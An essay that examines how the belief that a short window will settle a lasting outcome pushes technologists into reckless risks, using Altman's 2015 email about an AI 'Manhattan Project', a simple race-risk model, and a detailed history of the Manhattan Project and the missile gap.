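# How belief in a decisive moment leads technologists to take reckless risks

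## What the belief is and how it changes a decision

A decisive-moment belief is the belief that a short period will settle a lasting outcome and that one's own group must act within it. Scientists, officials, investors and company founders have believed this about atomic weapons, missiles, spaceflight, gene splicing, railways and artificial intelligence (AI), and sometimes they were right. The belief can make people accept a risk they would refuse in calmer circumstances, and the risk often falls on people who never shared the belief.

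Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, set out most of the reasoning in six sentences when he emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned startup-like pay, and offered to "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that evening, "Probably worth a conversation." *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a post in the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces Altman's whole email from the court exhibits.

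The conversation led to OpenAI, which the two men and their co-founders launched that December. OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that a dinner in July 2015 had centred on whether a new lab could catch up with DeepMind, Google's AI company, and stay level with it. The email is public only because Musk later sued. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found he had filed too late and did not rule on the merits. Musk's lawyers argue in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that Altman feigned Musk's fears in the email to get his money. The text of the email can't settle whether he did, and a founder who wants a rich man's help has good reason to sound urgent. But Altman had already published much the same worries in two blog posts earlier in 2015, which makes it less likely that he invented them entirely.

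### Three claims in one belief

The belief combines three independent claims. The first is that the time in which action can still make a difference will soon end, usually because a rival will get there first. The second is that the result will be permanent, so the loser can't catch up or undo it later. The third is that only the believers can act well, because all their rivals are too careless, greedy or hostile.

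Many decisions have a short window, a permanent outcome or only one person who can act, but not all three. A company that launches its product second has missed a window, but it may still overtake the leader within a year. Choosing a burial site for nuclear waste is about as permanent as human decisions get, but it isn't urgent. When a house is on fire, the window is short and the loss is permanent, but a neighbour with a garden hose is rarely the only person who could put the fire out.

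Altman's writing from 2015 supports the three claims very unevenly. He was most definite about permanence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and extinction is permanent. *Machine intelligence, part 2* added that what happens with the first such system "will be very important". He was much less sure about the window. He thought superhuman machines were "probably still decades away" and found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether the wait would be ten years or a hundred. So the email mentions who would get there first but not when.

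The claim that only we can act well is weaker still. A government laboratory or a group of universities would also have been "someone other than Google." The case for a project at Y Combinator needs the further premise that Altman's group would do better than the other candidates, and the email supports this only with the nonprofit structure, the promise about regulation and the guess that the group could hire many of the top fifty or so researchers. The remark that nobody can stop AI is a separate claim, which rules out the option that no one builds AI and leaves only the question of who will build it.

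People can check the three claims to different degrees. Spies, journalists and published results can reveal something about how far a rival has got. Permanence is harder to check, since it concerns what happens after the event. The claim about who can act well is the hardest, because the actors have to judge themselves. The founders of OpenAI ran into this problem within two years. Emails in Internal Tech Emails show that in September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator they had all feared DeepMind's chief might become.

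### When a risk is reckless

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the act and the circumstances he knew about.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a risk is "unjustifiable". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the rule, notes that someone pursuing a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. Belief in a decisive moment supplies this kind of purpose without reducing the danger. The believer can think of himself as a surgeon and the world as a patient who will die without the operation.

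But a surgeon normally has a diagnosis and the patient's signed consent. A reckless risk, then, is a large risk, usually to others, that someone takes without the assessment or consent its size called for, given what they could have known at the time. This is a little stricter than the criminal law, which looks to what the actor did know. Under this definition, a group that skips the safety study because time is short can't use its ignorance of the danger as an excuse. The courts do not offer a settled definition. *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, describes how the term has escaped precise interpretation in tort law for two centuries.

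In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström objects that the heads of AI companies take a risk that may be far larger, on behalf of eight billion people, and unlike the driver, they do not ask first.

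If every affected person had a veto, as a patient does, no large engineering project would ever go ahead. Häggström accepts that medical consent is not a workable model for such projects, and wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Very little technology has ever met that standard. Consent comes in degrees, from a public vote, through a legislature that knew the facts, down to a handful of colleagues. The larger the risk, the further up that scale the actors should have gone.

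The taxi example also shows that a bad decision is different from a bad outcome. If the driver jumps without asking, he will land safely 99 times in 100, but the decision is equally bad every time. A surgeon may also choose the right operation and the patient may still die. Häggström makes the same point about the first atomic test in July 1945. Physicists had examined beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He writes that it could not have, but that those in charge did not know that. A good outcome is weak evidence that a gamble was sensible, and hardly evidence at all if the gamble had a 1% chance of ruin.

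### How a rival changes the sum

Suppose that a group can either rush or wait. Rushing adds a probability p of a disaster that costs 100, in whatever unit one likes. Waiting gives a rival a probability q of winning, which costs 50, and rushing removes that loss. On average, then, rushing costs p × 100 and waiting costs q × 50. Rushing pays if

p × 100 < q × 50, or, more simply, p < q ÷ 2.

If the group thinks its rival has an 80% chance of winning, its expected loss from waiting is 40, and it will accept up to a 40% chance of disaster. If it puts the rival's chance at 10%, the expected loss is only 5, and it will accept at most a 5% chance of disaster. This eightfold difference comes entirely from the group's estimate of its rival's chances, since it has the same information about the danger in both cases.

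So whoever supplies the estimate of the rival influences the accepted risk as much as the people who study safety do. A group facing a 20% chance of disaster will go ahead if the estimate is high and stop if it is low. If the high estimate is wrong, the group may begin a sprint, which is a crash programme that puts speed above cost and caution because a rival seems close. A sprint against a rival who is not sprinting is a mistaken race.

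The other two claims affect the 50, which represents how bad losing would be. It is that high only if the loss is permanent and the rival would handle the technology much worse than we would. If the loser could catch up in a few years, or the rival is about as decent as we are, the figure might drop to 5. The limit would then be 4%, even with the rival at 80%. With the rival still at 80%, anyone who puts the figure above 125 considers losing worse than the disaster itself and gets a limit above 100%. They would rush into certain disaster rather than wait, so no finding about safety could change their decision.

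Rushing can be the better choice by this arithmetic, and the people who argue for it deserve to win when their inputs are right. With the rival at 80% and a real chance of disaster of 10%, the expected loss is 10 from rushing and 40 from waiting, so caution would be a serious mistake. Waiting can harm people too, and it isn't reckless to point this out.

Still, the sum leaves out a good deal, including how the losses are split between the builders and people who had no say. It adds the 100 and the 50 as though one party bore both. Suppose instead that the builders would bear the whole loss from being beaten but only a tenth of the loss from the disaster, with the rest falling on strangers. Their private limit at the low estimate of the rival is then 50%, where the full sum allows 5%. They could reach the higher limit without being wicked, just by counting only their own losses.

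A developer can also take a middle course between rushing and waiting. Suppose again that the rival has an 80% chance of winning if the developer waits, and that rushing carries a 20% chance of disaster, so the expected loss is 20 from rushing and 40 from waiting. A slower programme with proper checks cuts the chance of disaster to 5% and leaves the rival a 20% chance of winning. Its expected loss is 15, made up of 5 from disaster and 10 from the rival winning. Rushing is better than waiting, as its advocates said, but it is still the wrong choice because the slower programme is better than both. Shortly before he wrote to Musk, Altman himself had proposed measures of this kind: a new government agency to observe progress, outside reviews of some of the code, and a rule that a human must approve each round before software improves itself further. He doubted they would catch anything beyond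 accidental errors, but thought them worth trying.

The rival can have accidents too, and this possibility can raise or lower the limit. If a victorious rival would itself have a 20% chance of causing the disaster, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.8 × (50 + 20), or 56, so the limit rises from 40% to 56%. This is the reasonable version of the argument that if someone is going to build it, it had better be us. But if the rival would have been careful, and our rushing frightens it into rushing too, with its own independent 20% chance of causing the same disaster, the limit falls from 40% to 25% because we now have to count the risk from both programmes. Which effect is larger depends on how the rival responds, which theorists have studied with formal race models.

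Finally, the sum covers only a single decision. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warns that if this limit is applied separately to each new model, humanity is more likely extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. At exactly 2% per release, that point comes at the thirty-fifth release, and at the 5% limit from the example above, it comes at the fourteenth. People who believe in a decisive moment tend to think of the risk as one they take once, but if the next system or the next rival brings another such moment, they will have to take it again.

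### Which cases people remember

This is hard to test against history because the famous cases are famous for having gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Imagine a hundred rushed projects, all run by people who thought the moment decisive, ten of which end in disaster or a narrow escape. Historians will write about the ten. Their readers will notice that the people in charge always believed time was running out, and will conclude that the belief is ruinous, even though the other ninety teams believed it too. To know whether the belief makes disaster more likely, one would need records of those ninety and the failure rate among comparable teams that felt no urgency, and nobody has that data.

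The Altman email is an example of the problem. It became public through a lawsuit over a company that grew enormous, while no lawsuit has exposed the emails of founders whose laboratories quietly folded. The record is also biased in the opposite direction. No one would be left to record a gamble that killed everybody, so the record of very large risks includes only those that turned out well.

Letters, minutes and memoranda can show how the belief influenced a particular decision: who raised it, what they knew about the rival, and which safeguard they dropped because of it. A handful of such cases cannot show how often urgency leads to harm. It helps to include people who slowed down as well as people who sped up, and to look in each case for someone who had the same information and chose differently.

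Five questions apply to every case. What did the actors believe, and for which of the three claims did they have evidence? Was the belief true, and could they have found out at the time? What risk did they take because of it? Who bore that risk, and did anyone consult them? What, if anything, held the actors back? The restraint might have been their own doubts, a moratorium (an agreed halt to a kind of work until stated conditions are met), or an outside check (a person or body with the access and authority to delay or stop the project, and no stake in its schedule).

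## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1945

The Manhattan Project began because physicists feared, with good reason in 1939, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the summer of 1942 the fear was no longer justified, although nobody on the Allied side knew it. Evidence of this had reached the project by the end of 1944, but the work continued. A defence of starting the project may therefore not justify continuing it.

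### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, had fled Germany in 1933, thought of this kind of chain reaction later that year, and kept the idea secret. Now the people who seemed best placed to make it work lived in Nazi Germany.

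Many of the physicists who later joined the project were Jewish refugees, and *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the scientists involved, describes the moral and emotional weight this gave their work. Some knew their rivals personally. Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, had been a fellow student of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who became a leading figure in the German uranium work (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024).

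Szilárd drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. They warned that a single bomb, carried into a port by ship, might destroy the whole port. They added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), his name caused alarm because he had studied the nuclear reactions in stars and had close ties to the government, so he would know that such a weapon was possible.

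Einstein and Szilárd made modest requests. They wanted someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and money for university experiments, from private donors if necessary. The first official grant was $6,000. People who call for a new Manhattan Project, as Altman did in his email to Musk, mean the later crash programme.

That programme owed more to British and American calculations than to Einstein. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) notes that serious American interest dates only from 1941. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's history of the German project, points out that by the end of that year three studies had covered how much material a bomb needed, how powerful it would be and how to set it off. Roosevelt approved the effort in October 1941.

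Few believers in a decisive moment have had better grounds than the Manhattan Project's physicists. Germany had discovered fission, controlled uranium mines and still had first-rate physicists. Even a short Nazi monopoly on the bomb might have decided the war. With Hitler as the alternative, the claim that only the Allies could act well needed little argument. But nobody had seen a German bomb programme. The physicists knew from their own work how promising a bomb looked, and assumed their German colleagues had drawn the same conclusion.

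### What Germany decided

The German army drafted Werner Heisenberg and several other physicists in September 1939 to find out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. By 1941, according to Gottstein (2016) in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle, but that it would take many years and was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. The Nazi leadership accepted this. The army handed back the physics institute it had taken over, and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, offered support for a small reactor. According to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Heisenberg's meeting with Speer in June 1942 only confirmed the project's low priority. The Manhattan Project formally began that August.

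Gottstein spent twenty years at Heisenberg's institute and writes in his defence, so his account of Heisenberg's motives needs careful reading. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* begins at Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held the leading German scientists in 1945. According to Reed's summary of the book, they learned of Hiroshima there and began to concoct the story that they had worked on reactors rather than bombs out of principle. Even Gottstein rejects moral scruples and sabotage as explanations. He and Walker agree that Germany gave the bomb low priority by mid-1942, which is what matters for judging the Allies. In April 1945 an American team reached Heisenberg's last laboratory and found a small test reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

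According to Reed, the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 was pivotal for both sides. The Germans decided that a bomb would come too late to matter, while the Allies thought the war might last long enough for one to be decisive. From then on, the Allies mistakenly believed they were in a race. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* pairs their effort with the missile gap of the 1950s.

Heisenberg visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and the two men's accounts of what he was trying to say have never matched. Reed thinks that if Heisenberg had told Bohr plainly that Germany was not building a bomb, the Allies would probably have taken the message for disinformation and worked harder. A group that expects its enemy to lie about a weapon can't learn much from a denial. To find out the truth, it needs to see the laboratories, and the Allies could not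 do that until their armies reached the continent in 1944.

### Whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley. There Teller raised a different danger, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Light nuclei can fuse at very high temperatures, as they do in stars, and fusion releases energy. If a bomb made the nitrogen nuclei that make up most of the air fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. The reaction might then spread around the planet.

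Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday home. Compton recalled that they agreed they needed more experiments to rule the danger out. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2023) reprints in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

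The most detailed surviving account of the reasoning is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the first test. It compares two rates.

One is the rate at which hot air gains energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electron volts, millions of times what a molecule gives off when it burns. The gain per second depends on how densely the nuclei are packed, how fast they move, how often a collision ends in a reaction and how much energy each reaction releases. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists exaggerated the gain by assuming that nuclei close enough to touch always reacted and always released the full 17.7 million electron volts.

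The other is the rate of loss. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The authors called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second.

The factor is the energy the hot air loses divided by the energy it gains. If it is below 1, the air gets hotter and the reaction can spread, and if it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies. The factor was very large at low temperatures and shrank as the temperature rose. Its lowest value was about 1.6, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan prints with the interview, so the air would still lose more energy than it gained.

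A margin of 1.6 is small when the planet is at stake, and Wellerstein thinks the authors were a little uncomfortable with it. But the margin would fall that low only if the air reached tens of billions of degrees, and a bomb heats it to a few million. The hot region would also have to be large, because the helium nuclei fly about 57 metres through air before they stop, and a smaller fireball would lose its energy to the surroundings. To heat a ball of air that size, a bomb would have to split every atom in more than a thousand tonnes of fuel, and the core of the first bomb weighed about six kilograms.

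Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded in their 1946 report that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built an accelerator to measure the nitrogen reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the number. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the whole calculation, and they reached essentially the same answer.

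The bomb could not have set fire to the air, but how sure the physicists were of this is harder to establish for 16 July 1945, when they exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. In 1991 Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it had never crossed his mind that morning. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down the earlier concern. Bethe's earlier statements support this. Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination, and Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was calling it "simply impossible".

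Others were less certain. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, saw the flash and thought for a moment that the air had caught fire. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test, in July, had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because they had reasoned further beyond the known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to say this, but he was right about the missing data. Most likely, the physicists were very confident and had sound arguments, but lacked the measurement that would have settled the question.

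### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and appears to be an error.

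Bethe rejected the three-in-a-million figure outright when the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in 1975. He wrote that ignition is "not a matter of probabilities". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Bethe also thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, who had died in 1962 and could not settle the question. The physics supports Bethe, at least about where the figure came from. A calculation like the one in LA-602 gives a ratio of two rates, and a ratio of 1.6 cannot be converted into a probability of three in a million. Compton may have put a figure on his own remaining doubt, or Buck may have turned a loose remark into a rule.

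If the limit was real, it still allowed a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. That equals an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, not counting anyone born later. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He thought losing the race was the lesser disaster, so a finding about safety could have changed his decision.

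Bethe's certainty has a weakness of its own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has given the risk on the condition that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Even an argument that ignition is impossible only makes the first term zero.

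The Berkeley group made at least one error about fusion in the summer of 1942. Bethe recalled, in a longer transcript printed in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, that they thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, very easily, but it turned out to be very difficult. If the chance of a flaw in the nitrogen argument was one in a hundred and the other figure stays at one in a thousand, the risk comes to ten in a million, above Compton's supposed limit. These inputs are guesses, and the second may be far too high. The bomb fell short of the required temperature and size by huge factors, so a single mistake would hardly have been enough to close the gap. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments reduce the remaining doubt, and the physicists had several.

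*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* fairly presents the episode as an example of care under wartime pressure. Someone inside the project raised the worst case, and some of the best physicists alive checked it. The physicists deliberately overestimated the danger and returned to the question after the war. But everyone who judged the answer worked for the project, and there is no sign that they put the question to Roosevelt or to Harry Truman, who succeeded him in April 1945. Hitler may have heard about it. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule. Belfield lists this among Germany's reasons for abandoning the bomb, although the time and materials required are enough to explain the decision.

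### The calculation that failed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of six million tons of TNT, according to a caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). The bomb yielded 15 million tons because lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, produced extra fusion fuel when struck by fast neutrons. The designers had treated lithium-7 as almost inert.

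Fallout fell on inhabited atolls, and the Americans evacuated more than 200 islanders only two or three days later. It also covered the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

The Bravo test gives only limited reason to distrust the physicists of 1945. The Bravo team was estimating the most likely yield, so any surprise could push the result up or down. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit, so for every uncertain number they chose a value that made disaster look more likely. An error by a factor of two and a half in a best guess is bad luck or bad work, but it may do no harm in a figure that was already exaggerated.

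Conservative assumptions protect only against reactions that someone has thought of, and Bravo's designers had overlooked one. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report also leaves out a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction could never have ignited anything, but the physicists had not checked that beforehand.

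### People nobody warned

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) counts more than 400 official spectators at the Trinity test. Nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles, some on ranches less than 20 miles away, and the army warned none of them. It had monitors in cars and an evacuation plan that it did not use. It told the newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a result in time for Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. Because of this deadline, the test went ahead on a night of thunderstorms, on a date that the project's own meteorologist had advised against.

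A 2010 review for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation levels in some public areas after the test were about 10,000 times what the rules now allow. Residents recalled that ash fell for days. Many drank rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own cows. Five days after the explosion, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, advised Groves to hold any further test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. Reines later reviewed the evidence at Los Alamos, in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, to judge what further tests might do to American "lives, well-being, and property". Someone should have answered that question before July 1945. Congress did not offer the New Mexicans compensation until 2025.

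The doctors expected fallout to be a danger, unlike ignition of the atmosphere, and the army could have reduced that danger with little effort by waiting for better weather or moving families for a few days. Secrecy prevented this, because if the ranchers had known why they had to leave, other people might have found out. The fallout risk fits the definition of a reckless risk much better than the ignition risk does, even though the possible harm was millions of times smaller.

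The project's doctors also injected people with plutonium. Factories were about to produce it by the kilogram, and the doctors needed to know how much stayed in the body so they could set safe limits for workers. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in 1995 on 18 people who received injections between April 1945 and July 1947. The first was Ebb Cade, a Black construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in hospital with broken bones after a car crash. He received 4.7 micrograms. The committee found that, with one possible exception, the patients had probably not consented, because nobody told them they were in an experiment that would not help them.

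Protecting the workers was a good purpose, and haste might explain an experiment without proper consent in April 1945. But most of the plutonium injections took place after Japan had surrendered and the race was over, which shows that people who break a rule in an emergency can keep breaking it long after the emergency ends.

### Why the work went on

Allied scientists who followed the armies into Europe reached Strasbourg in November 1944. They found evidence among von Weizsäcker's papers that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The Manhattan Project was then near its peak in staff and spending, which Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* dates to around 1944. The project cost $2 billion during the war.

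Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. He had had doubts for some time. In an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay, he explains that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. But the Americans were taking so long that he saw little reason to fear Germany would be first, an inference anyone at Los Alamos could have drawn.

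In 1985 Rotblat wrote an essay on why the other scientists stayed, and the museum page *Rotblat Account* reprints part of it. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all of these were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

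Rotblat was recalling conversations from forty years earlier, and having left the project himself, he may have judged those who stayed too harshly. He also could not test his explanation at the time. Security officers showed his superior a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union, and although Rotblat disproved the charges, the head of security still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He was the only scientist who acted on the news about Germany, but he could not use it to persuade anyone else. He told colleagues instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

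Rotblat also reported that Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat admitted that he did not remember the exact words. If his memory is right, Groves saw the Soviet Union as a rival before Germany was defeated.

The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work, so its scientists had time to think about what would come next. A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck, including Szilárd, completed a report on 11 June 1945. They argued that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years whatever the Americans kept secret, so lasting safety depended on an international agreement. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for such an agreement and start an arms race. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren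 island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

Compton sent the report to the War Department with a covering note saying that it had not weighed the lives a quick end to the war might save. Four scientists advised the government on the bomb: Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Five days after the date of the report, they answered that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Their argument was serious, because a failed demonstration might have stiffened Japan's resistance. But all four held senior posts in the project, so none could act as an outside check.

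Szilárd then tried to reach Truman directly with a petition dated 17 July, which seventy Chicago scientists signed. They wrote that the original purpose of the work had been defence against a German bomb, and that this danger had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility himself. They warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without control, cities would live in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

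Szilárd's petition never reached Truman. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Szilárd agreed to send it through official channels, which were the scientists' only way to object and ran through Groves, the man with the greatest stake in the schedule. Compton passed the petition to Groves's deputy on 24 July, and the deputy passed it to Groves. The order to bomb Japan went out on 25 July. Groves kept the petition until 1 August and then sent it to the office of the Secretary of War, where it stayed. The bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

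Seventy signatures do not show that most scientists opposed using the bomb. Compton had ordered a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that month. The largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though the wording left unclear whether that meant bombing a city. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15% wanted the bomb used in the most militarily effective way.

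### Whether the defence of starting covers continuing

Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he would not have lifted a finger. He was judging himself by what he learned afterwards, and starting was the right decision on the evidence available at the time. In 1939 he and Szilárd knew that Germany had a lead, and the step they proposed was small. In 1941 British and American studies suggested that a bomb was practical, and the war was going badly. Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would get the bomb first justified a very large effort. Scientists could refuse to take part, as Lise Meitner, the refugee physicist who had helped to explain fission, did. But if everyone with her skills had refused and the fear had been correct, the result could have been terrible.

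The same defence holds until late 1944, because Germany's decision of 1942 was secret and the Allies had no safe way to confirm it. It weakens quickly after Strasbourg and fails completely after Germany surrendered in May 1945, since neither Japan nor the Soviet Union was close to a bomb. The danger worth accepting should then have dropped sharply, but the project went faster. Momentum seems to explain much of this, since the factories were already running and the scientists were months away from learning whether their design worked.

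There was a separate, reasonable case for continuing. The war in Asia was killing soldiers and civilians in great numbers every month, and an invasion of Japan might have killed many more. A weapon that could end the war sooner was worth having, and delaying it risked more deaths. But this argument was new and rested on new facts, so someone free to say no should have decided again whether to continue. Truman learned the details only on 25 April 1945, when his advisers were already discussing how to use the bomb and hardly discussing whether to finish it. The need to end the war quickly also does not justify the failure to warn the ranchers in New Mexico, since a warning would have delayed peace by a few days at most.

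It also leaves out the effect on the next rival, which the Franck committee tried to include. Belfield suggests that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but this is a guess, because nobody knows how hard the Soviet Union would have tried if the Americans had held back. The Soviet programme had low priority during the war, but spies at Los Alamos kept it informed, and Stalin ordered a rapid expansion after Potsdam. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and from then on the Americans had a rival that really was building the weapons they feared.

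## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons from 1949, but it had no quick way to deliver them to American cities. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a warhead there in about half an hour. The Soviets tested one successfully in August 1957, and on 4 October a rocket of the same type put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The United States did not test an ICBM successfully until November 1958. By then many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of these missiles and a long lead. They called this lead the missile gap, but in 1961 the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

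### Why a few hundred missiles seemed decisive

On 7 November 1957 a panel of outside experts warned President Dwight Eisenhower of the gap in a secret study, the Gaither Report. The forecasts peaked the following summer, when Daniel Ellsberg started work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In his memoir, which *Are you really in a race?* quotes at length, he recalled that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, or even by 1959 if the Soviets rushed, and thousands later in the decade.

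The United States relied on bombers to deter an attack, and bombers on a runway are easy to destroy. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the intelligence agencies' joint estimate of 7 June, worked out how many launchers the Soviets would need for different attacks. With about 50, they could be confident of exploding a warhead over each of the 25 main American metropolitan areas, but the bombers would survive to retaliate. With about 100, they had a moderate chance of severely damaging the bombers' bases, and with about 200 they could also hit the less protected missile sites. The larger attacks would work only with almost perfect surprise and timing.

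After a Soviet strike like that, the United States might be unable to hit back. Soviet leaders could launch one or use the threat of one to demand concessions. But the danger would not last. The Americans planned to base many of their missiles in hardened sites from 1963, and the Soviets would then need several thousand launchers to destroy them. Ellsberg estimated that the Soviets would have this opportunity from 1959 to 1962.

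Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND thought they understood the danger of a Soviet surprise attack better than the generals, Congress or the president. Ellsberg worked seventy hours a week in his first summer there. He and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest members of their department, declined RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect it.

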